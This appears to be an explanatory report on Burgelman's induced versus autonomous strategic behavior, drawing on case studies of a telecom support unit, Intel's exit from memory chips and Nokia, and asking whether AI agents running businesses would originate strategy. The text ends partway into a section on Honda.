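# Induced and autonomous strategic behavior, and whether AI agents would originate strategy

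## What is the difference between induced and autonomous strategic behavior?

Induced and autonomous strategic behavior are terms from research on how large companies arrive at their strategies. Both refer to initiatives that people below top management start. Induced strategic behavior fits the official strategy at the time the initiative begins, meaning top management's account of what the firm does and aims at. Autonomous strategic behavior falls outside that account. Robert Burgelman, a management scholar at Stanford, set out the distinction in *A Model of the Interaction of Strategic Behavior, Corporate Context* (1983) and argued that changes in a company's strategy follow autonomous initiatives. The distinction has a new use now that companies hand operations to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and memory to pursue a goal over many actions. An agent might run a business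 well but never start anything its owners did not already have in mind, in which case any change of direction would have to come from somewhere else.

*From Autonomous Strategic Behaviour to Emergent Strategy* (Mirabeau, 2009) follows ten years of projects in a telecommunications company's customer technical support unit. As the company bought other firms, it also acquired their test laboratories. A project named Lab Consolidation cut the number of labs, moved the equipment and connected remote staff to it. The project counts as induced because it served two aims the unit's managers had already stated, which were standard service across products and a smaller workforce.

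Supportability began in the second half of 1999, when a director assigned three people to one product that kept failing in customers' networks. They built tools to catch faults early and fix them faster. Supportability counts as autonomous because it conflicted with two of the support unit's policies, even though the work seems to fit such a unit's purpose. Engineers had to charge their time to customers' cases, but those building tools could not charge all of it. The unit also wanted standard services, and these tools served a single product. In early 2001 "product supportability" became one of the unit's official objectives, and by 2003 the team had 59 people.

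The two projects differ in how they related to the official strategy when they began, not in the work itself. Both were sensible attempts to make support cheaper or better.

### The 1983 argument

In 1962, the business historian Alfred Chandler proposed that structure follows strategy, meaning that top managers decide where the firm is going and then organize it to get there. Burgelman (2015), in *My Own Book Review*, recalls finding a case that did not fit. His doctoral research at Columbia in the 1970s traced new ventures inside a large diversified firm, first through their history and then in real time for almost a year. The firm had a separate division for new ventures, which on Chandler's account should have followed a strategy of diversification. But ventures had already sprung up in several other divisions, and the firm set up the new division at least partly to cope with them, before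 top management had a diversification strategy.

Burgelman's 1983 model allows structure to follow strategy and strategy to follow structure. Ordinarily, top managers have a strategy, build an organization around it, and get initiatives that fit. Meanwhile, other people start initiatives that the strategy does not cover, the organization adjusts to accommodate some of them, and top management then revises the strategy. In Burgelman's summary, the current strategy induces some behavior, and changes in strategy follow other, autonomous behavior.

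Part of this is true by definition. A new direction that starts as an initiative below top management must start outside the old strategy, or it would not be new. But the claim that new directions start as things people at those lower levels have already begun doing, rather than as top managers' ideas, could be false.

The official strategy, which Burgelman calls the concept of corporate strategy, is top management's theory of why the firm has succeeded and how it will keep succeeding. Managing Research Library's glossary entry *induced strategy process*, which follows Burgelman's later work, divides this strategy into four parts: what the firm is good at, in which products and markets it can win, what it stands for, and what it is trying to achieve.

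The structural context is the set of controls that keep initiatives in line with that theory. It includes formal controls such as the organization chart, budgets, planning rules, measures and rewards, and less formal ones such as whom the firm recruits. A small firm needs few of these controls. In a large firm, managers at several levels act at the same time on their own information, and the official strategy would fail without them. The controls can also block the strategy they are meant to support. In Mirabeau's retelling, the American telephone company US West meant to enter cellular service, but it had a decentralized structure and monitored profits closely, and the cellular projects did not look profitable soon enough.

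An autonomous initiative has trouble getting through this machinery because it doesn't meet the usual terms. It needs a strategic context, the process in which managers argue for an unofficial initiative until top management can amend the strategy to include it. Champions, people who put their effort and reputation into winning support for an initiative, do much of the arguing. According to Managing Research Library's *autonomous strategy process*, top managers start out not knowing whether the initiative matters or whether the firm has the skills to pursue it.

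Burgelman described this process as variation, selection and retention, terms borrowed from evolutionary theory. Initiatives supply the variation. The structural context selects initiatives that fit the official strategy, and the strategic context selects a few that do not. The official strategy is what the firm retains. Each time top management amends it, the budgets and measures that apply to the next round of initiatives change too. So Supportability was autonomous in 1999, but the same project would have been induced if someone had started it in 2002.

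In a second 1983 paper, *Corporate Entrepreneurship and Strategic Management*, Burgelman argued that a firm needs both autonomous initiatives, which give it diversity, and an official strategy, which gives it order. He thought top managers' critical contribution was to recognize strategy more than to plan it. He advised them to control how much change happens and how fast, but to leave most of its content to others.

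For Burgelman, an initiative is autonomous when the firm does not know whether it can do it well, whether the initiative is a small improvement or a big leap. A new microprocessor is an induced project at Intel, although development costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the factories cost billions, because Intel knows how to do that kind of project. Autonomous initiatives usually start small.

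### Why autonomous does not mean emergent

This distinction overlaps with the better-known one between deliberate and emergent strategy. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, place real strategies on a continuum from deliberate strategy, which leaders intended and the firm carried out, to emergent strategy, a pattern in what a firm does that nobody at the top had intended.

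The terms "autonomous" and "emergent" differ in whose intentions count. A champion can act with full intent, and the result can still be emergent from the firm's point of view. Burgelman says that autonomous behavior usually consists of deliberate actions by leaders below the top. The director who set up Supportability, for example, knew what the team was for.

A single project can be autonomous from its first day, but an emergent strategy is a pattern, so one has to wait and see whether the project lasts. Mirabeau and Maguire (2013), in *From Autonomous Strategic Behavior to Emergent Strategy*, trace emergent strategy back to autonomous projects that won wider support. An autonomous project that fades leaves only what they call ephemeral strategy. In the support unit, Mirabeau found that 15 of the 17 induced projects lasted, as did five of the seven autonomous ones.

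A survival rate of five out of seven is surprisingly high, given that Managing Research Library says most autonomous initiatives fail for lack of resources. The unit may well have had more failures than anyone could find ten years later, because short-lived projects leave few documents behind.

Mirabeau, Maguire and Hardy (2018), in *Bridging practice and process research to study transient manifestations of strategy*, go further and call autonomous behavior a necessary precursor to emergent strategy. But this follows from their method, which defines emergent strategy as autonomous projects that last. If emergent strategy is defined more loosely as a pattern nobody at the top intended, it could arise without a champion at any level. For example, software that sets a shop's prices might cut a few of them each week to match a competitor, and after a year the shop would be a discounter without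 anyone having taken autonomous initiative.

### Telling the two apart in data

Classifying a project afterwards as induced or autonomous is harder than the definitions suggest, because people forget what the official strategy used to be or assume it was the same as the present one. Mirabeau and colleagues therefore work from documents of the time. The researcher divides the study into periods, collects what top management wrote in each one (plans, annual reports, newsletters), and extracts the categories that managers used to describe their strategy. The researcher then uses lower-level records, such as operators' reports and performance summaries, to list projects with their start and end dates. Finally, the researcher compares each project with the categories in force when it began and marks it as consonant with, dissonant with or unrelated to each one.

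In that last stage, the researcher may call a project autonomous if it matches none of the categories, or only if it clashes with at least one. Mirabeau and colleagues describe the clash rule as more conservative. This is true for projects unrelated to the strategy, which only the no-match rule counts as autonomous. But the no-match rule is more conservative for projects that match some categories and clash with others. Supportability, for example, clashed with cost recovery and standard service but indirectly helped two other official aims, product quality and customer satisfaction. It is autonomous under the clash rule, but under the no-match rule it is autonomous only if one ignores the indirect help. Even a textbook example therefore depends on a coding decision, so a count like "seven out of 24" deserves some caution.

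Whether a project counts as autonomous also depends on when it began. In late 2004 a director in the same unit moved some support for optical products to India, in a project that closed within months. Off-shoring later became official policy in the unit, and Mirabeau lists it among the deliberate strategies. The Indian project still counts as autonomous because it came before the policy.

The other autonomous project that faded was Customer Advocacy, a team that handled customers' non-technical problems. Mirabeau had played a leading role in it, so the account draws on inside knowledge but carries an obvious risk of bias about why the project failed.

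### Two meanings of "autonomous"

People who write about AI also use "autonomous" to describe a system that can act for long periods without step-by-step human direction. Operational autonomy is a clearer name for that ability, which is different from autonomous strategic behavior.

Suppose an AI agent runs a company's warehouse unsupervised for six weeks. It reorders stock, drops a supplier, renegotiates a freight contract and schedules repairs. If the company's official strategy is to run cheap and reliable warehouses, all of these actions are induced, no matter how long the agent works unsupervised or how clever its choices are.

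Mirabeau's study describes the reverse combination, in which a manager with very little operational autonomy pursued a strategically autonomous project. The manager, who worked in the support unit, wanted to merge two databases so that engineers could see their cases in real time. The merger needed money from the information systems department, which refused in early 2005, and the project wasn't funded until late 2006. It was strategically autonomous because it would cost money and bring in no revenue at a time when the official strategy called for profitable services.

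Evidence that AI agents can work alone for increasingly long periods therefore does not show that they would start anything outside the strategy. It is still indirectly relevant, because an agent that must ask permission before every step has little room to start an unofficial project.

### A four-part test

The test below turns the definitions into questions to help judge particular cases, human or AI. It was written for this report and is not Burgelman's own.

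1. Was the initiative outside the official strategy in force when it began?
2. Did it begin at the operating level, below top management, without a request from above?
3. Did it commit resources?
4. Did top management later ratify it, that is, make it part of the official strategy?

An initiative is autonomous strategic behavior if it meets the criteria for strategy, origin and resources. It is still autonomous if top management rejects it, because ratification determines only whether the initiative changed the firm's strategy.

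A project that starts with a request can still be autonomous if the manager chooses to pursue it. One of Mirabeau's autonomous projects, a call center that answered in French and Spanish as well as English, started when a customer told a manager that it wanted service in French. The customer had no authority over the manager, and the manager's director thought the idea was expensive and the customer was an exception, so pursuing it was the manager's choice. A request from someone who can give orders is different. The three people on the first Supportability team were doing what their director had told them to do, so the initiative was the director's. An AI agent that works on a manager's unofficial project is in the same position as those three.

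The condition about resources distinguishes strategic behavior from mere suggestions. Anyone can propose a new line of business in a memo, and a language model will write many such memos on request. The initiatives Burgelman describes compete with official ones for money and people. For an AI agent, the resources might be cash, computing, staff time or a promise to a customer. The database merger is a borderline case because, for most of two years, it seems to have used little except its manager's effort.

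Five of the support unit's projects come out as follows.

| Initiative | Outside the official strategy? | Began below the top, without a request from above? | Committed resources? | Ratified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab Consolidation | No | No, it was part of a company effort to cut costs | Yes | Already official |
| Supportability | Yes | Yes, a director began it | Yes, three people at first | Yes, in 2001 |
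| Trilingual call center | Yes | Yes, after a customer's complaint | Yes, French-speaking operators | Yes, in 2001 |
| Customer Advocacy | Yes | Yes, a director began it | Yes, new staff | No, it closed in 2001 |
| Optical support in India | Yes | Yes, a director began it | Yes, an overseas operation | No, it closed in 2005 |

### When the mandate is "make a profit"

The test works only if there is a specific official strategy, and people who put an AI agent in charge of a business may not supply one. If the whole instruction is "make a profit," almost anything the agent could sensibly start falls within it, including selling a new product, dropping the old one, moving to another city, or closing the shop to trade currencies. Only actions that aim at something other than profit fall outside the instruction, and those look more like malfunction or disobedience than new strategy.

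Whether a project counts as induced or autonomous depends heavily on the mandate. Each of the support unit's seven autonomous projects had some commercial case behind it, such as fewer outages, cheaper engineers or happier customers. If the unit's mandate were "make a profit" instead of its actual policies, all seven would count as induced, even though nobody had done anything differently.

A very detailed mandate causes the opposite error, because even modest work outside it counts as autonomous. The unit's official categories were sometimes as specific as closing customers' cases within 48 hours. One of the seven was a tool that laboratory staff wrote to keep track of their own equipment, which qualified because it cost money and earned none. Another team later used the tool to work out what to charge customers, but at the start it was hardly strategic.

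For Burgelman, an official strategy covers a firm's objectives, skills, markets and values. "Make a profit" states only an objective, so it is hardly a strategy by that definition. Under such a mandate, finding that everything an agent did was induced means little. So does crediting the agent with an autonomous initiative because it chose what to sell, since the instruction left that choice to it. It is fairer to compare an initiative with the fullest account of the business that exists when the initiative begins, such as a plan the owner has approved. An agent that runs a snack shop under such a plan for three months and then starts repairing bicycles has gone outside the plan.

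This works only if someone other than the agent backs the plan. If the agent wrote it alone, and the owner wants profit but has no other views, the agent is both top management and the operating level. If it then starts repairing bicycles, management has simply changed its mind. Burgelman drew the distinction for firms in which some people state the strategy and others, lower down, start new projects. A lone agent with a wide mandate has no such separation between levels until the owner forms some view of what the business is.

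## How does an unofficial initiative become official strategy?

An unofficial initiative becomes official strategy when people below top management keep it going until it shows results, and top management then rewrites the strategy to include it. Burgelman worked out the steps in between from his doctoral research on ventures in a large American technology firm, where he interviewed 61 people who worked on six major projects then under way.

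Burgelman and his thesis adviser, Leonard Sayles, turned the research into a book, *Inside Corporate Innovation* (1986), where they call the firm a "most difficult case." It was a multi-billion-dollar company, but most of its experience was in routine large-scale production and in marketing commodities, so the new ventures could draw on little of it. Burgelman and Sayles say a venture may take more than a dozen years to develop fully. Burgelman watched for less than a year and saw no venture go through every step, so he had to piece the sequence together from ventures at different stages.

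### From idea to amended strategy

A venture began in research and development, when someone matched something the technology could do with something customers needed. Burgelman calls this technical and need linking. The people who do it know the technology and perhaps a few potential customers, but they can't tell whether the firm would want the business. They decide what to spend their time on, and they risk mostly that time and some standing among colleagues.

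Next the idea needs a product champion, who has to show the firm a working product before it will pay to develop one. A champion can get around this by persuading colleagues to lend time or equipment before anyone has formally approved the project. If the product reaches the market, the venture's manager pushes hard for sales, which Burgelman calls strategic forcing. Sales give the venture momentum partly because executives who can't judge the technology can understand sales figures. Burgelman observed that both success and failure were self-reinforcing.

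Before a fast-growing product can become official strategy, the middle managers who oversee the ventures combine it with skills from elsewhere in the firm and work out what larger business it could belong to (strategic building). They also define the new field in terms that top management can act on (delineating) and make the case for it to them (organizational championing). They know the venture well enough to judge it and their superiors well enough to guess what will persuade them. They have to decide whether to keep backing the venture, and they may have the most to lose personally, since they have put budgets and reputations behind a business that the official strategy doesn't mention.

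Top managers then decide whether to amend the strategy. They know the firm's finances and its other commitments much better than they know the venture. If they accept the venture, they make it part of the strategy after the fact, which Burgelman calls retroactive rationalizing. They risk losing the firm's capital and confusing everyone who relies on the strategy to know what to work on.

Burgelman had started from a model of capital investment by Joseph Bower of Harvard. In that model, people define a project, a manager gives it impetus by sponsoring it, and the structural context shapes what they all do. The model left out much of what the middle managers were doing. With an ordinary investment, the strategy already covers the business, and the firm only has to decide whether to fund the project. With a venture outside the strategy, the firm must first decide whether to be in that business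 at all. Burgelman added a process for making this decision, which can end in rejection, and named it strategic context determination.

### Why recognition and not planning

Burgelman's claim that top managers contribute more by recognizing strategy than by planning it follows from what managers know at each stage. At the start, a plan for an autonomous initiative would be a guess. A few years later, the initiative may have customers, sales and trained staff, and someone has to work out what strategy they amount to. In *Corporate Entrepreneurship and Strategic Management*, Burgelman argues that top managers can still get ventures that retroactively fit their vision, provided they learn fast and let middle managers redefine the strategic context.

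He adds, as Managing Research Library summarizes it, that top management can legitimately amend the strategy only once it is reasonably certain that the initiative is viable. This makes sense because the official strategy directs budgets and rewards across the whole firm, and amending it early would commit them to an unproven initiative.

But the rule depends on someone funding the initiative in the meantime. Managing Research Library notes that an initiative without a link to the strategy can remain overshadowed by the main business, with too few resources to show what it could do. When such an initiative fails, top management can't easily tell whether the idea was bad or the money ran out.

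The wait can also be very long. Burgelman and Sayles cite research by Ralph Biggadike, who found that new ventures took 10 to 12 years on average to earn the same return on investment as mature businesses. They also cite Norman Fast's survey of 18 companies with new-venture divisions, nine of which no longer operated by 1976, after lasting four years on average. Some of the nine had grown into ordinary operating divisions, so not all of them had failed. Still, a venture could easily lose the division that protected it long before it earned a normal return. So in practice "viable" has to mean something weaker than "as profitable as the rest of the firm," such as steady growth in sales, and managers can argue about whether a venture meets that standard.

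There is also evidence that top managers sometimes do more than recognize initiatives from below. *Raising Radicals*, a study of 136 internal ventures in Fortune 1000 firms, tested the prevailing theory that the most innovative ventures have champions at the bottom of the firm. It found evidence for both bottom-up and top-down championing, and for a dual role in which one person both champions the product and sponsors it within the organization. In 2005, Bower and Clark Gilbert similarly revised Bower's model so that a project could start at any level of the firm. Burgelman's account therefore describes one common route to a new strategy, and "critical contribution" is probably too strong a claim about all ventures.

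### Mirabeau and Maguire's four components

The ten-year study of a telecommunications company's support unit shows the middle of the process in more detail. Mirabeau divided 1997–2006 into 20 half-years and used 89 strategy presentations, about 2,000 company emails and 30 interviews. Seven of the 24 projects were autonomous, and Mirabeau and Maguire based their model on those seven.

The interviewees were eight directors, 12 managers and 10 project managers, with nobody above them. The reasons given for a vice president supporting or blocking a project therefore come from subordinates or slides. This is a weakness for understanding ratification, because the study covers how people asked for approval in much more detail than how anyone decided to give it.

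The model has four components. People define a project, using either a new idea or one that someone in the organization has already had. They mobilize wider support in the form of money, equipment or staff time. They present the project as consistent with the official strategy. They embed it in the organization by giving it a team, written procedures and targets.

Bower had thought of impetus as a manager's willingness to sponsor a project. Mirabeau found that it also came from colleagues in other units and from customers. The trilingual call center, for instance, stalled until the manager for the Caribbean and Latin America found that he or she needed a Spanish service too and assigned staff to work on it. With requests from two regions, the managers could describe using local languages as a standard way of doing business, and the unit officially wanted standard processes.

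Most of the autonomous projects that lasted became part of the strategy through that kind of redescription. Mirabeau distinguishes three ways of bringing a project and a strategy together: linking the project to an existing heading in the strategy, modifying a heading, and introducing a new one. Four of the five lasting projects were only linked to existing headings. Supportability was the only one that added a new heading, although Burgelman's account leads one to expect new headings.

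The merger of two databases shows how linking can win funding for a project that was previously refused. Its manager first argued that better data would save staff time, but the information systems department refused to pay. Later, a software supplier stopped supporting one of the systems, and the manager argued that keeping it would mean heavy license fees. Operational managers had meanwhile begun asking for live data because they had a new official target of closing customers' cases within 48 hours. The department then funded much the same project.

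So ratification can be a much smaller step than a change of strategy. Someone accepts that a project fits what the firm already wants, and the firm starts doing something new while the official description of its strategy stays nearly the same. This makes ratification easier to get, harder to see afterwards, and possibly easier to give without much thought.

### Supportability from start to finish

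Supportability is the best project to follow because it went through every step and changed the strategy. The director who set up the first small team left its work largely open, and many of the early ideas came from the team.

The team first looked for support in its own unit. Other product groups had already built similar tools separately, so the team collected them. It then worked with experts from across the unit to write a common specification of what makes a product easy to support. The company's design groups were harder to persuade because they preferred features that would bring in revenue soon. But one design manager paid for the engineers directly, which kept them from being called away to emergencies in the support unit.

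A customer then helped, more or less by accident. The team had built a supportability feature into a new product despite resistance from its designers. When the company demonstrated the product, the customer said it would want that feature if it bought the equipment, and the feature became a selling point.

Meanwhile the project's backers were meeting executives, who wanted lower operating costs, and explaining how much cheaper it would be to support better-designed products. One director recalled that they first pushed the idea upward and that senior executives later came looking for it. In 2001 the unit's strategy presentation listed product supportability as one of four pillars of its service. In 2003 the heading became "Design for Supportability," which extended the aim from the support unit's own tools to the way the company designed new products.

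The project also benefited from a lucky reorganization. Around 2000, the support unit reorganized by function instead of by product. The team moved out from under a single product director and could work on all products, and its new head reported to the vice president. By late 2001 it had 17 people. Scorecards that compared products and supportability checks in the design process followed. By 2005–2006, the design organization had taken over responsibility for supportability as a product attribute.

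These steps overlapped. The backers were still arguing for changes to the strategy in 2003, two years after the team first appeared on the organization chart. The project also changed, at least as much as the strategy did, which eased its original conflicts with two of the unit's policies. It became a standard service by covering every product, and moving development costs to the design organization relieved the support unit of costs it could not recover.

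### Four paths, and two projects that vanished

Mirabeau sorts the seven projects into four paths, according to whether the idea was new or recycled and whether its backers began by promoting it or by carrying it out.

| | Promoted first | Carried out first |
|---|---|---|
| New idea | Supportability | Follow the Sun, Customer Advocacy, optical support in India |
| Recycled idea | Database merger, trilingual call center | Equipment-tracking tool |

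The two initiatives that vanished, which Mirabeau and Maguire call ephemeral, are both in the same cell. Only people who already control staff or money can start work first, and if they fail to win support later, someone has to dismantle what they built. People who recycle an idea have an advantage because they can wait for better conditions or use work that others have already done. For example, the support unit's laboratory staff had shelved their equipment-tracking tool as too expensive. The Supportability team picked it up, adapted it to customers' networks and tied it to a revenue target of more than $30 million.

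Customer Advocacy, the team for non-technical problems, grew from five people to 17 within a year. It reached that size before anyone had agreed to fund it long term, whereas Supportability reached 17 people only after becoming official. Engineers liked the advocates because they took over work the engineers didn't want, and customers liked them too. The team's manager tried to charge for the service and found one customer willing to pay for a full-time advocate and another willing to pay for a half-time one. The manager recalled that this would have covered half of the team's overhead, which seems optimistic for a team of that size. But the group that issued billing codes refused to create one, saying the service was not standard. The vice president thought the team was a good idea but in the wrong part of the company. When staff cuts came in 2001, the team had neither income nor an official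 purpose, and it closed.

The Indian project ended faster. The director trained the optical support staff in India to take harder calls, which they handled successfully. But other product groups were building up in Turkey, and the director had not sought their support. Top management chose Turkey for everyone before the director had made a case for India. The director later said the idea was right but the location and timing were wrong.

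Mirabeau attributes both failures to missing steps. The advocates failed to get another unit's help or to link their work to the strategy, and the Indian project failed at those steps and at embedding. The work itself did not go badly in either case. An initiative can evidently pass a practical test of viability and still fail because its backers lacked allies, which is a problem for the idea that top management simply waits to see what works.

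Seven projects are too few to show that promoting first is safer, though, and how they are sorted is debatable. Supportability counts as promoted first even though the director assigned three people to it at the outset. Follow the Sun is in the same cell as the two failures but counts as a success. In that project, teams in Australia, France and North America passed customers' problems along as the working day moved around the world. The director behind it could spend without asking, and it ran for more than two years although the vice president reportedly never believed in it.

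"Success" is also a low bar here, because a project had to last only four half-years to count as emergent strategy. The trilingual call center, which counted as emergent, ran for about two years, and the company ended Follow the Sun in 2003 to cut costs. Customer Advocacy, which counted as ephemeral, lasted 18 months, about six months less.

### Four functions

Across both studies, an initiative needs people to do four things before it becomes official.

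- The **originator** starts something outside the official strategy.
- The **champion** spends effort and reputation to win support for it.
- The **sponsor** controls money, staff or equipment and commits some of it before the initiative is official.
- The **ratifier** has the authority to make the initiative part of the official strategy, and does so.

| Function | Supportability | Trilingual call center | Customer Advocacy |
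|---|---|---|---|
| Originator | A director | A call center manager | A director |
| Champion | The director and the team's managers | Two regional managers together | The director and the team's manager |
| Sponsor | The director, later also a design manager | The Latin American manager, at first | The director, until the staff cuts |
| Ratifier | The support unit's top management | A committee | Nobody |

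One person can fill several of these roles. The director behind Supportability filled three at the start. The roles can pass between people who have little to do with each other, as when the laboratory staff built the tracking tool and the Supportability team later championed it. The sponsor seems to be the hardest to do without. Burgelman and Sayles report that Eric von Hippel, who studied ventures in many lines of business, always found a manager who ran the venture and an executive who funded it and linked it to the parent company. The sponsor's rank mattered less, since he found no significant correlation between a venture's success and the sponsor's distance from the chief executive.

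The champion and the ratifier are the roles that most need to be separate. A champion has already decided the initiative is good and chooses the evidence that will help it. If the same person also decides whether the initiative becomes official, nobody is left to turn it down.

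## Did autonomous initiatives really redirect firms?

In a few well-documented firms, initiatives from below top management clearly helped change the firm's direction. But top management or an outside event also contributed to the change in every case, and nobody has measured how often such initiatives succeed. The best-known case is Intel, which Burgelman used to develop his theory further in papers published in 1991 and 1994.

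### Intel's move from memory chips to microprocessors

Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce founded Intel in 1968. In 1970 the company introduced the DRAM, a memory chip that needs constant refreshing to hold its data. Burgelman (1991) notes in *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* that Intel long saw itself as "the DRAM company."

The microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processing unit on one chip, began with a 1969 order to Intel from Busicom, a Japanese calculator maker, for a set of custom chips. Ted Hoff, an Intel engineer, thought the design was too complicated and proposed a general-purpose chip that software could adapt to different calculators. Intel brought out its first microprocessor in 1971. The idea came from an engineer and lay outside Intel's memory business, but Noyce, who was running the company, encouraged it almost from the start.

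Meanwhile Intel was losing the memory market. Its share of DRAM sales fell from 83% in 1974 to 1.3% in 1984, according to findvalue23 in *History*, an investor's blog. Japanese firms made better chips for less. Lécuyer (2019) reports in *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* that about 75% of the chips they produced in 1986 were usable, compared with about 60% for American firms. Yet Intel's identity hardly changed. Andrew Grove, who ran Intel with Moore in the 1980s, recalls in a passage quoted by Commoncog that ten years into the business Intel "still stood for memories."

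Intel's factories could switch fairly easily between DRAMs, microprocessors and EPROMs, which are memory chips that keep their data when the power is off. Intel's official rule for allocating capacity was to maximize the margin per wafer, the disc of silicon that a factory cuts into chips. If a wafer of DRAMs earns $200 more than it costs to make, and a wafer of microprocessors earns $800 more, the rule gives the next free slot to microprocessors for as long as Intel can sell them. If competitors then push the DRAM margin down to $50, DRAMs lose slots to EPROMs as well, and capacity moves out of DRAMs without anyone deciding to close that business.

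Burgelman claims, in Lécuyer's summary, that mid-level managers had in effect taken Intel out of DRAMs by allocating capacity this way in 1983 and 1984, and that Moore and Grove endorsed the choice afterwards. The dates fit this account. Top management still had to decide at the end of 1984 whether to leave the business, according to Burgelman's *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (2005). FAB's *From memory to microprocessors* recounts that in mid-1985 Grove asked Moore what a new chief executive would do. Moore said that a new chief executive would get out of memories, and Grove suggested that the two of them do it themselves. Intel told its staff about the decision on October 10, 1985, and announced its 386 microprocessor a week later, according to The Chip Letter's *Intel's Transformation 2.0*.

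Even after top managers ratified the change, Intel lost $173 million in 1986, closed plants and laid off staff. But Rumelt points out in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that the decision was easier because microprocessors were already profitable and growing. That supports Burgelman's view that top managers do better to recognize a strategy that already works than to plan one from scratch.

### Was it autonomous?

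The Intel story contains two initiatives, though people often tell it as one. Hoff's microprocessor was arguably autonomous strategic behavior. The shift of factory capacity more than ten years later is harder to classify, because the managers who made it were following an official rule.

The margin rule was part of Intel's structural context, but it no longer matched the official strategy. Intel was still officially a memory company, while the rule shifted factory capacity to the most profitable products. No manager needed to champion a new direction. The shift was an emergent strategy, more like the pricing software that turns a shop into a discounter than like Supportability. An AI agent that allocated capacity by the same rule would also have taken Intel out of DRAMs, without originating anything.

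Whether Intel's exit from DRAMs counts as induced or autonomous depends heavily on whether one takes the official strategy to be "make memories" or "make whatever is hard to copy." Lécuyer describes the firm's strategy in the 1970s as being first to market with a complex chip, charging high prices for it, and dropping it once competitors had copied it and cut the price. One could argue that the exit followed this strategy, making it induced behavior that came late because people were attached to the product. That probably goes too far, since dropping one generation of a chip is a much smaller step than giving up the whole line.

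Intel may also have been lucky, as Burgelman suggested. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change*, a simulation study of the theory, examines the other conditions that had to hold. Intel had spare resources, convertible factories, and skills that carried over from one kind of chip to the other. A margin rule favors a new business only if it can already show a profit. An initiative that needs a different factory and different skills will look unattractive until someone has spent heavily on it, so a margin rule would probably reject it.

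According to the same study, timing matters because funding a new business too early weakens the old one, which is still paying for both. If the money comes too late, the new business takes longer to build its skills and support itself. Burgelman thought that a quicker exit from DRAMs would probably have served Intel worse. He may be right, but Intel left only once, in 1985, so its history can't show what would have happened if it had left in 1982.

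Top management's decisions also contributed to Intel's recovery. Chip makers normally licensed at least one other firm to produce their designs, because customers wanted a second supplier. Moore and Grove refused to do this for the 386, which let Intel control its price. Craig Barrett, the new head of manufacturing, ordered a thorough reform of the factories along Japanese lines. Lécuyer considers this reform a necessary condition for Intel's comeback, though not the only cause, and complains that earlier accounts largely ignored it. So Burgelman's account explains why Intel had another business to turn to and why its capacity had already moved there, but not why Intel then did well enough to become the world's largest semiconductor manufacturer by 1992.

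### Intel under Andrew Grove

Intel's later history suggests that a firm need not always rely on initiatives from below. Grove was chief executive from 1987 to 1998. Burgelman's *Strategy Is Destiny* (2002), which reports a twelve-year study of the company, describes the earlier Intel as an "internal ecology" in which many initiatives competed for resources. Under Grove it came to resemble the "rational actor" of older strategy theory, in which a leader sets the direction and the whole organization acts on it at once. Grove's direction was to make microprocessors for personal computers, and Intel grew enormously.

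Burgelman thinks leaders seldom align a large organization this closely. But the alignment also made Intel rigid. The more its success depended on the personal computer, the harder it was for anything else to win support. Burgelman follows several new ventures from these years, including a videoconferencing product called ProShare and a group of networking businesses, to show where the process of winning support failed. When Barrett succeeded Grove and looked for growth beyond microprocessors, Intel was struggling to combine Grove's discipline with its earlier capacity for renewal.

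The Grove years show that a firm can prosper for a decade while one person at the top sets its direction. They are weaker evidence that neglecting new ventures did harm, because we don't know how ProShare and the others would have done with more support. They might have failed anyway, as most ventures do, and it can be sensible to withhold support from a doubtful venture when the main business is earning so much.

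### Nokia and two plans that came to nothing

Nokia also famously changed direction, from tissue paper and rubber boots to mobile phones. In *Near-Histories and Strategy Emergence*, Lamberg, Vaara and colleagues (2025) trace part of this change to two plans that were never realized. They used more than 9,000 pages of archive documents, over 350 press articles and interviews with 21 former executives and industry experts.

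The first plan came from the Finnish government, which announced in April 1974 that it would set up a state-owned electronics conglomerate. Electronics was then the smallest and least profitable of Nokia's four divisions, and the conglomerate would have competed with that division in every field. Nokia lobbied against the plan and delayed it. But in December 1975 the government decided to turn its electronics agency, Televa, into a company that would head the conglomerate, and Televa began looking for a partner.

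In May 1976 the telecommunications unit of Nokia's electronics division urged the firm to acquire Televa. Kari Kairamo, Nokia's chief executive, won over leading Social Democrats at private meetings in a company villa. By October an internal memo called the acquisition an "absolute objective." The two companies started a joint venture in January 1977, and Nokia bought a majority of Televa in 1981. The purchase nearly doubled the electronics division's workforce and brought expertise in digital telephone exchanges and radio phones. By the mid-1980s electronics was Nokia's largest division.

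The second plan began in September 1986, when Volvo's chief executive, Pehr Gyllenhammar, called his friend Kairamo to propose working together on car electronics. Kairamo was enthusiastic and gave the project a task force and a budget. Most of Nokia's divisions wanted nothing to do with it, and one planning officer called Kairamo's vision "megalomaniac." But managers at Nokia Mobile Phones were interested, and that November one of its research managers proposed a new group for car electronics at Hermia, a technology park in the city of Tampere.

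The Volvo talks were failing by the time Hermia opened in 1988. Kairamo died that December, and the new top management canceled most of his large projects, but Hermia continued. Half of its 1989 budget came from headquarters' money for Volvo-related work, and half from a Finnish state agency funding research on driverless cars. The mobile phone managers spent much of this money on digital mobile phones. An April 1989 memo lists mobile data and phone interfaces among the areas the unit should work on. Its engineers later built the prototype of the Nokia Communicator, an early smartphone, and kept it secret from the company's other research units.

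Lamberg and colleagues say that the managers effectively hijacked the process. This is the clearest autonomous behavior in any of the famous cases, because people below the top took money meant for one purpose and spent it on another they believed in. Yet researchers who used the usual method, comparing Hermia's stated purpose with Nokia's official plans, would have classified it as induced, because the chief executive wanted car electronics.

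The Televa purchase is quite different, and it is hard to call it a change from below. A unit inside the electronics division suggested it, but as a response to a threat that a government had created, and the chief executive did most of the work on the purchase.

Standard histories of Nokia emphasize decisions that top managers made in the early 1990s. Lamberg and colleagues acknowledge that picking episodes as important and then concluding that they were important risks circular reasoning. To judge how much the two episodes mattered, they therefore asked what would probably have happened if each had gone differently or not occurred. They find it hard to see Nokia taking the same path without the two episodes, but they allow that another path might have led to a similar place, significantly later. They know the archives well and judged carefully, but they also knew how events turned out,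 and nobody can test what would have happened otherwise.

### Two accounts of Honda

Honda's entry into the US motorcycle market is probably the most disputed case. In 1975 the Boston Consulting Group wrote a report for the British government on why Britain's motorcycle makers were losing to Japanese ones. According to the report, Honda lowered its costs by selling huge numbers of small motorcycles in Japan, then used those low costs to win the American market, first with small machines and later with big ones.

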